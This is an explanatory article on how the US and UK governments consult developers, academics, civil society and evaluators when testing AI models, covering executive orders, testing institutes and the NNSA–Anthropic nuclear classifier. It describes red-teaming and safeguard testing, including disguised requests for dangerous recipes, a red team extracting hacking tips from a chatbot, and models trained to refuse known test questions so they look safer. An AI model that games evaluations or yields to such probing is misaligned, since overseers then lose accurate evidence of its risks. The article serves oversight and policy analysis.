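# Consulting AI laboratories, academia, civil society and third-party evaluators in government AI testing

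## What does it mean for a government to consult outsiders when it tests AI?

In government AI testing, public bodies examine an AI model to find out what it can do, how it fails, and whether its protections hold. Private companies own most of the models that governments want to test, and much of the skill needed to test them is found in those companies, in universities and in a small number of specialist organisations. So governments bring in outsiders, on terms that vary considerably.

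President Joe Biden gave one set of terms for such consultation in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which he signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop a plan for building AI evaluation tools and "testbeds" (facilities equipped for rigorous, repeatable testing), and to carry it out as far as the law and the budget allowed. The Department of Energy was a reasonable choice because its national laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. At a minimum, the tools had to measure whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work for "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, meaning models somewhat more capable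 than those of the day.

Under the last sentence of the section, the Secretary "shall, as appropriate, consult with" third-party evaluators, civil society, academia and "private AI laboratories", and "shall use existing solutions".

### How much the clause required

"Shall" is the usual word for a duty in American legal drafting, but "as appropriate" removes most of that duty because it let the Secretary judge when to consult, whom, and about what. A Secretary who met two companies and no university could have claimed to comply. This section of Biden's order also has no comment period, no minimum number of meetings, and no requirement to publish the advice or explain why the department rejected it. Under section 13(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a group that the department ignored could not have sued under it.

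The loose wording was avoidable, because Section 4.6, a few pages later, is stricter. It covers powerful models whose weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's outputs) anyone can download. It required the Secretary of Commerce, without the qualifier "as appropriate", to seek input from the private sector, academia, civil society and others "through a public consultation process", and then to write a report to the President based on that input.

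The instruction to use existing solutions appears twice in section 4.1(b), once qualified by "where possible" and once unqualified, so on paper the duty to reuse tools was at least as firm as the duty to consult people. The department could reuse tools without consulting anyone, for instance by adopting a published benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) without contacting the university that wrote it. In practice, officials would probably have to ask outsiders which tools exist and which of them work. Perhaps that is why the two duties share a sentence, though the order gives no explanation.

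Section 4.4(a)(i)(A) contains a very similar clause that leaves out civil society. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate whether AI could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and to consult experts from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academia and "third-party model evaluators", again "as appropriate". Secrecy might explain the omission, since discussing how a model could help someone make a pathogen is itself dangerous, but that explanation fits badly with section 4.1(b), which also covers nuclear and biological threats and includes civil society. Different officials may have drafted the two passages. The Secretary was still free to consult a non-profit, but the clause did not require it.

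None of this is in force, because President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, as one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed another order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so. The revocation immediately ended the instruction to consult, but the fate of any tools the Department of Energy had already built depended on the review. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, addresses some of the same subjects with different partners.

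### The four groups, and the institutes that consult them

None of the 33 entries in the definitions section of Biden's order defines AI laboratories, academia, civil society or third-party evaluators. The ordinary meanings of these terms are clear enough for typical members of each group, but leave some cases uncertain.

A "private AI laboratory", or developer, is a company that trains AI models, such as Google DeepMind. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government institute test their models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Only developers have the unreleased models and the records of how they made them, but they also sell the models being tested.

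Academia includes universities such as Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, announced that it had awarded the university $6 million to set up a joint centre on its campus for research on testing and evaluating AI.

Civil society includes non-profits, advocacy groups and professional bodies. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, was founded in 1945 by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project and has a long record in weapons policy. The federation argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the country must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith".

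A third-party evaluator is a non-government organisation, separate from the developer, that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. METR, a non-profit in California, is among the best known, and much of its work measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help. METR could also count as civil society, and a professor who tests models under contract could count as both an academic and a third-party evaluator.

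Specialised institutes now do much of governments' AI testing. The American one, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and many NIST documents have since replaced "AI" with "SI". According to NIST's web page for CAISSI, the centre makes voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The page mentions neither universities nor civil society. The British counterpart, with which it has run joint tests, is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's science and technology ministry.

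It has become less clear who directs the American institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), that the White House connection had raised concerns about the institute's independence after its officials were asked to report informally to an office there.

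### What the tests are

People in this field use "evaluation" for several activities that produce different kinds of evidence, and an outsider who is good at one may be useless at another.

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, a tester might give the model fifty programs that each contain a known security flaw and count how many flaws it finds. In April 2026, CAISI ran a capability evaluation of this general kind on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The model's weights are downloadable, so CAISI could test it without the developer's help. A more expensive kind of test measures "uplift", or how much more people can do when they have the model. One group of volunteers attempts a task with the model, a similar group attempts it with only a search engine, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

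Biden's order defines red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find a system's flaws and weak points, often with the developer's help. Red-teamers don't work from a fixed list of questions. One might pose as a locked-out customer and try one story after another until a bank's chatbot reveals someone else's account details. Red-teaming produces a list of failures without a score. If the list is empty, the result is hard to interpret because the system may be sound or the red team may not have been very good.

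A test of safeguards checks whether the protections around a capability work. Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and its developer has trained it to refuse and added a filter to block any answers it still gives. The tester sends a hundred requests for the recipe, some plain and some disguised, and counts how many get an answer. Biden's order treats safeguards separately from capability. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the class of powerful models that most worried the drafters, covers a model with dangerous abilities even if the developer has put safeguards on it, because the capability is still there if the safeguards fail or a user removes them.

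Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance in any of these tests. A model that fails a coding problem on its first try may solve it once it can run its own code, read the error messages and start again. Repetition alone can make a large difference. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 10% chance on one attempt becomes about 65% over ten. Two testers can therefore honestly report 10% and 65% for the same model on the same problem. A reader who doesn't know how much effort each put into elicitation can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

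An audit examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and "assessment" for any activity that involves one or both. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims in order to give others assurance about them. If a developer claims that only twenty employees can copy its model's weights, questioning the model won't settle whether that is true. An auditor would ask for the access logs, interview the security staff and perhaps try to obtain a copy. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do such audits, so they have an interest in the case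 for auditing, but the definitions don't depend on that case.

### Who decides, and who has to comply

Officials and companies often call any contact with outsiders "consultation" or "partnership". The arrangements are easier to tell apart by who makes the decision and who has a duty as a result than by these labels.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who has a duty | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
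| Consultation | The agency | The agency, at most a duty to ask | Energy and the four outside groups, section 4.1(b) |
| Coordination | The lead agency, working with another agency | Both agencies, through the president's chain of command | Energy and the agencies in charge of other infrastructure sectors, section 4.1(b) |
| Contract | The agency sets the question and the contractor reaches the findings | Both, under the contract's terms | Defense and the National Academies, section 4.4(a)(ii) |
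| Delegation | The outsider, whose result counts as official | The agency, which accepts the result, and whoever is under test | A private garage that passes or fails a car in Britain's yearly roadworthiness test |
| Required audit | The auditor, within limits that lawmakers set | The company, which has to admit the auditor | The yearly audit of a listed company's accounts |

Of these, consultation gives outsiders the least power. In November 2026 the American institute published a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22, 2027. Anyone may choose to comment, but NIST will decide what the final guide contains.

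Coordination within government is harder to distinguish from consulting outsiders because the vocabulary overlaps. Section 4.1(b) of Biden's order tells the Secretary of Energy to act "in coordination with" other agencies, while section 4.2(b) tells the Secretary of Commerce to act "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. These officials all answer to one president, who can settle their disagreements, whereas universities and companies don't answer to the president and have no such route of appeal.

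A drafter can write a much firmer requirement, as section 4.4(a)(ii) shows. It gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, for a study of how AI could raise or lower biological risks. Under the contract, the Academies would have a specific task and a right to payment. They would also reach their own conclusions, although the section left the department free to ignore them.

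The reporting requirement in section 4.2(a)(i) of the order fits none of the rows. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies building the most powerful models report, among other things, the results of their own red-teaming. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Reporting was mandatory, whereas companies could decline to be consulted. But developers would have chosen what to test and how, within any guidance NIST had issued, and the section did not require an outside audit of the results before they reached the government. Laws passed later elsewhere did require independent auditors.

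The testing agreements that CAISI signs with developers are also a mixed case. The company volunteers access, CAISI runs the tests and reaches its own findings, and the company still decides whether to release the model. The agreement can bind both sides on matters such as access and confidentiality without requiring either to act on a bad result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover some frontier developers.

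## Why would a government that can run its own tests need outsiders?

A government that signs testing agreements comes to depend on companies that it can't command and that have products to sell. It could instead hire its own chemists, weapons scientists and programmers and test every model itself. The British and American governments have hired such people but still seek outside help. A bigger budget would remove only some of their reasons for doing so.

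### What each group can offer

The strongest reason to involve developers is that they have the models. Before release, only the developer and those it gives access can run a new model, and most leading American models stay on servers under the developer's control even after release. A government can test a model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, without the developer's help.

Developers also know a great deal about elicitation because they have spent months trying to get the most out of their own models. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, a handful of companies still hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government tries to catch up. But people can take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, and AISI has recruited from AI companies. Its red team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot,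 according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Elicitation also includes getting a model's best work on a long, difficult task, which may depend more than breaking safeguards does on knowing how the developer trained it. AISI's researchers don't receive that information. Developers have a commercial reason to report reassuring results, though, so an agency may want their technical help without relying on their conclusions.

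Third-party evaluators know how to build tests. In February 2025 the American institute announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments. The first product was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry and supplied knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied the expertise and staff to write the test. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, while the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and Scale's researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

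DualChem supports the case for evaluators, but it came out 20 months after the agreement. At the time of the agreement, Scale had the method ready but not the test. Scale's policy chief also told FedScoop that the company could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about, which is a sales pitch as well as an offer of help.

Academics can judge whether a test measures what its makers say it does. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice gets from a model. A score of 67% on a set of questions doesn't show this, because it measures the model alone. A novice might receive a correct answer and still fail in the lab. NIST's own measurement scientists could make the same criticism, so academics probably add independence here more than knowledge.

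Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, used that independence when they examined Anthropic's report on its tests of two models. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. Government testers might well have noticed this too, but a confidentiality agreement could have stopped them from publishing it.

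Civil society groups hear about harms that appear only after people start using a model, such as a chatbot that talks patients out of taking their medicine. Officials who test an unreleased model have no user complaints to learn from.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear risk shows most clearly why an agency and a developer might need each other. If a model answers a question about weapon design, a physicist at the company could check the answer against a textbook. But the physicist might need classified information that the company doesn't have to judge whether the answer would help a real weapons programme overcome an obstacle. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile for the Department of Energy, has that information but doesn't own the commercial models. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), an NNSA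 official called it a "national security imperative" to test whether AI can produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. The month before, Biden had issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

NNSA and Anthropic began working together in April 2024, and Anthropic has published an account of how they divided the work. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They used what they learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two kinds.

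The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked, but NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't hand over its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and they repeated the process.

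In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the errors therefore came from weapons-related prompts. If *c* is their share of the test, then 0.052 × *c* = 0.038, so *c* is about 0.73. Of the roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

Eighty trials is a small sample to support a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that makes no mistakes in 80 trials could still have a true error rate of almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a much lower rate would matter in real use, where nearly all conversations are innocent. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were worrying, a classifier that caught 95 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

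Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, used the added context to identify these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on live traffic but gave no error rates for that traffic. It also didn't describe what NNSA's year of red-teaming had found, so the public can't tell how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons.

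Still, neither side could easily have built this alone. Anthropic needed the indicators and someone qualified to check the labels. NNSA might have tested a downloadable model by itself, but it couldn't have put a filter on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's account mentions no university, civil society group or third-party evaluator apart from the department's national laboratories, so the case is good evidence for bringing in developers but not evidence for or against involving the other groups.

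### The 2024 report on weapons threats

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) consulted more widely for the report on CBRN threats that Biden's order required. It finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on June 21, according to MeriTalk. In the report, then-Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas wrote that his department had worked with the Department of Energy, specialists in AI and in CBRN threats, developers, academics and outside evaluators. His list closely follows the order's instruction, and neither includes civil society. Despite its title, the report concentrates on chemical and biological agents, as CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) notes.

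DHS reported gaps in AI companies' knowledge. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the risks it identified include developers' differing approaches to safety and their "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the DHS office that wrote the report, said that the developers all wanted to do well but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the department concluded that this uneven expertise and the dual-use nature of the science made it "vital to encourage continued interaction among industry, government, and academia".

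Several of the recommendations would have the government share knowledge with outsiders. DHS proposed training evaluators and red teams in CBRN threats, including specific high-risk materials, if they passed background checks or obtained security clearances. It wanted agencies to agree on what information about AI and CBRN to classify, and the government to write standard lines of questioning for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It also called for a standard framework for third parties to test models before release. Defense One (2024) pointed out that none of these findings was enforceable, though DHS said they would help shape the office's policy.

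It is hard to tell how much difference the consultation made. Officials could have guessed that software companies lack experts on nerve agents, but they were less likely to know, without asking, that companies were handling the problem in different ways and felt unsure about it. DHS also noted that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research and development.

### Agencies that can't compel access

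Because of that legal gap, a developer's willingness to cooperate matters as much as its knowledge. Biden's order did compel companies to report to the government, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. But the text in the Federal Register required them to provide "information, reports, or records", which is less than letting officials run the model. Trump ended the reporting requirement when he revoked the order.

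Executive Order 14409 relies on developers' cooperation. It encourages them to give the government early access to their models but doesn't require it, and it disclaims any intent to create a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Commerce Department's older testing programme is also voluntary, so any of the five developers that Insurance Journal (2026) listed as participants could presumably leave.

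One part of the order tells officials to assess the hacking abilities of AI models and makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and codes, responsible for deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can't opt out of this part, and officials may not tell them the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. But having the right to assess a model doesn't give the agency the means to do it. The agency could use a released model as a paying customer. Customers can't switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, though, or buy access to a model that its developer hasn't offered for sale.

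AISI has no regulatory power either, but in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model for safety testing. In return for access, AISI's red team tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and they try to fix them. An arrangement like this can last while both sides benefit, but it gives the agency a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

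Relations can also break down for reasons unrelated to testing. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The month before, during that dispute, the White House had invited Anthropic to discuss new voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The government also has blunter powers. Simula notes that an emergency export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic responded by shutting down both models for everyone. A company that knows officials can do this may find it harder to refuse a voluntary test, but the directive gave testers no access.

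### Staff, money and time

The American and British institutes are small for their workload. In May 2026 The New York Times put the staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at roughly 100, while AISI itself claims more than 100 technical staff alone. Staff outside the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), which seems to cover several years. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the American institute's budget of $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's, which would make AISI's annual budget around $80 million.

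ABC News calls the American institute, CAISI, "tiny" but gives no headcount. In an April 2026 letter, U.S. House members (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion the previous year, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. NIST (2026) has asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027, just above the $26 million a year that the Institute for Progress considers the minimum for a limited version of the centre. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

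The American institute has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also doing the director's job.

Outsiders can make up for some of this shortage, but consulting them also takes staff time, because someone has to read the advice and know enough to judge it. More money would reduce the shortage but wouldn't give the institutes access to a model that a developer refuses to share.

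Outsiders can save time when agreements and tests are already in place. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It could hardly have done so without access from the developer and tests of its own. Where officials and outsiders first have to negotiate an agreement and write a test, as with DualChem, the model may be outdated by the time they finish.

### Whether the public believes the results

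Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded AISI, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The same objection applies to a government with a stake in the outcome. NIST said it wanted more money for CAISI partly to speed the global adoption of American AI and secure "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. An agency with that aim might be reluctant to report that a leading American model is dangerous. Outsiders who had seen the tests could vouch for them or raise objections.

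Outsiders who advise in secret may improve a test, but they do little for public trust in it, and in 2026 the American institute, CAISI, became more secretive. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that publishing would help other researchers and discourage businesses from using unsafe Chinese models. By November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't released it by September.

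### The case for testing alone

There is a serious argument for leaving testing to government experts with security clearances. A test loses value as its questions spread, because a model that has trained on them can score well without having the underlying ability. A developer that knows the questions in a test for dangerous abilities could also train its model to refuse exactly those questions, making it look safer than it is. Some test material is itself dangerous, because a list of signs that someone is building a weapon also reveals what matters in building one. Each outsider given access adds to the risk of a leak. Outsiders also slow testing, because officials have to arrange contracts and clearances and wait for comments while developers keep releasing models.

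Executive Order 14409 comes close to this approach for hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the benchmarking process classified, and everyone the NSA's director must consult about designating a model is a government official. Developers and researchers receive the assessments only "as appropriate". NIST protects its questions less secretively. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a platform, launched by NIST in July 2026, that grades models on its own exclusive data.

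Excluding outsiders doesn't fully address the sound worry about leaks. When officials test a model on a developer's servers, the developer could in principle read their questions. Preventing this requires the developer's cooperation, because it must either agree not to look or let the agency run the model in the agency's own facility. The nuclear classifier also shows that an agency can share part of what it knows and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can keep tests secret too. Scale, for example, withheld DualChem's questions so that models couldn't learn them.

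Another reason, according to the Federation of American Scientists, is that outsiders can catch the government's mistakes. Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable, since the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

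The proposal addresses concerns about leaks better than concerns about independence, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The centres would also have no more power than the NSA to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

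## How do governments consult outsiders in practice?

A US agency that wants outside help with AI testing has about six ways to get it. The more open ones mostly gather opinions. To test an unreleased model, the agency needs a private arrangement with the company that owns it.

| Instrument | Who can take part | What the agency gets | What becomes public | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
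| Request for information | Anyone | Facts and opinions, before it has drafted anything | The questions and usually the answers | Few, and the agency owes no reply |
| Public comment on a draft | Anyone | Objections to a specific text | The draft and usually the comments | Strict for binding regulations, loose for voluntary guidance |
| Advisory committee | People the agency appoints | A group's joint advice | Members, most meetings and papers | Federal Advisory Committee Act |
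| Research consortium | Organisations that apply and sign an agreement | Staff time, data and tools | Usually the member list and finished guidance | Federal technology-transfer law |
| Testing agreement | Developers that volunteer | Access to models, including unreleased ones | The agreement's existence, sometimes some results | Mostly the agreement's own terms |
| Contract or grant | Bidders or applicants the agency selects | Specified work (contract) or research the recipient largely directs (grant) | Usually the recipient and the amount | Procurement or grant law |

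### Open invitations

An agency that doesn't yet know what to write can publish a list of questions, called a request for information. NIST issued one in December 2023, soon after President Biden's executive order required it to write guidelines for evaluating and red-teaming AI. Anyone could answer, but respondents decide what to reveal, and a company is unlikely to explain on a public website how its newest model fails.

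A draft, such as NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, gives outsiders something definite to criticise. An agency's duty to address their comments depends on the kind of document. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a binding regulation must generally consider the comments and explain its final choice, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency ignored a serious objection. NIST's guide is voluntary, so a biologist who finds a flaw in its method can't force NIST to respond.

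### Committees, balanced and otherwise

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the US government sets up or uses a group of outsiders to get their collective advice. The group's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The agency must file a charter stating the committee's purpose, announce meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, and make the minutes and papers available. It can close a meeting to discuss classified material or trade secrets, but must give its reasons in writing.

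Congress can also specify the balance of members on an advisory committee. When it created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in 2020, it told the Secretary of Commerce to draw members from universities, companies, non-profits, civil society and federal laboratories.

The openness rules are easier to enforce than the balance rule. In 1989 a consumer group lost a lawsuit over a food-safety committee that it considered too close to industry. The three appeals judges disagreed about what balance required, and one thought the rule gave courts no standard to apply. The Act also doesn't cover officials asking people for their individual views. An agency could therefore meet five developers separately and hear much the same advice from each without having to notify the public.

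President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to create its AI advisory board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. That section lets the Secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, and the Secretary need only publish a notice giving the committee's purpose and members. Since the 1972 Act already allows closed meetings on classified subjects, the exemption mainly removes the requirement to balance the committee's membership and the need to justify each closed meeting.

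The board's 22 members, announced in April 2024, included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The board focused more on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, than on testing models. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

### NIST's consortium and its testing platform

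The broadest of these arrangements was the consortium that NIST set up around its AI Safety Institute. It started in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations, including developers, universities, non-profits and local governments. Membership later grew to more than 280, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Organisations applied by describing the expertise, data or tools they could contribute. SC Magazine reported that OpenAI and Anthropic joined in the first month to help develop guidelines for AI testing and risk management.

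Members generally signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard form for joint work between federal laboratories and outsiders. By law, both sides may contribute staff and equipment, but only the outside partner may contribute money. A large company can easily lend an engineer, but a small non-profit has to find the salary elsewhere, so a long member list doesn't mean that all members had the same influence. Members also gained no right to test each other's models.

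The American institute's agreement with Scale AI, which produced the DualChem chemistry test, has the same legal form but only one partner. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the agreement grew out of the company's contacts with the institute when the institute was new. He also said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which leaves Scale to make the tools.

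NIST did more of the work itself for its July 2026 grading platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Because NIST keeps the test data private, outsiders can't easily check whether the questions are good. Judging by its first subjects, the platform mainly measures useful performance and leaves tests for dangerous abilities to other programmes.

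### Testing agreements

The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed the first two American testing agreements in August 2024, as memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements provided access to models and covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

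When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing in more detail than the 2024 announcement did. Developers "frequently" hand over versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can measure a dangerous ability without first having to get past the model's refusals. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce of government specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

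Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST didn't list the changes. Its 2024 announcement mentioned safety improvements, whereas the 2026 one mentions "voluntary product improvements" and understanding the international competition in AI. Both are press releases, so the different wording may reflect the administration's vocabulary more than what the testers do. Neither announcement specifies a minimum testing period, a deadline for handing over a model, or a right for CAISI to publish its findings.

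The agreements are voluntary, so a company that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could legally release the model without submitting it for testing, as The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out. The article argues that companies take part partly because they prefer the agreements to legislation. If so, an administration that says it favours light regulation gives them less reason to take part, because it weakens the threat of a law.

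### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created another route to unreleased models, but only for testing their hacking abilities. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The departments had 60 days to design the system, and the offices they consult include NIST, whose centre holds the testing agreements.

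The first task was to build classified benchmarks for hacking ability and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director designates each covered model after consulting other officials.

For the second task, the White House told the departments to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is training would count as covered, for example because it suspects the model could break into well-defended computer networks. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

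The order leaves some of the timing open. The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that allowed only three days would still comply. Officials would presumably need to use the model to decide whether the order covers it, but the order sets no time limit for that assessment.

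The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, so that these partners can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, could have the model search its software for flaws before criminals had anything as capable. Elsewhere, the order says that organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

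The developer then decides whether to release the model publicly. The order authorises no mandatory licence or clearance, so the NSA's director can't use the designation to keep a covered model off the market.

The departments do not have to consult universities, civil society or third-party evaluators. Outsiders might receive money under the grants section, which gave budget officials 30 days to look for federal grant funding for people developing AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. Such grants pay for better defences and do not give recipients a role in testing frontier models. Officials are free to consult more widely, and they may have done so without announcing it.

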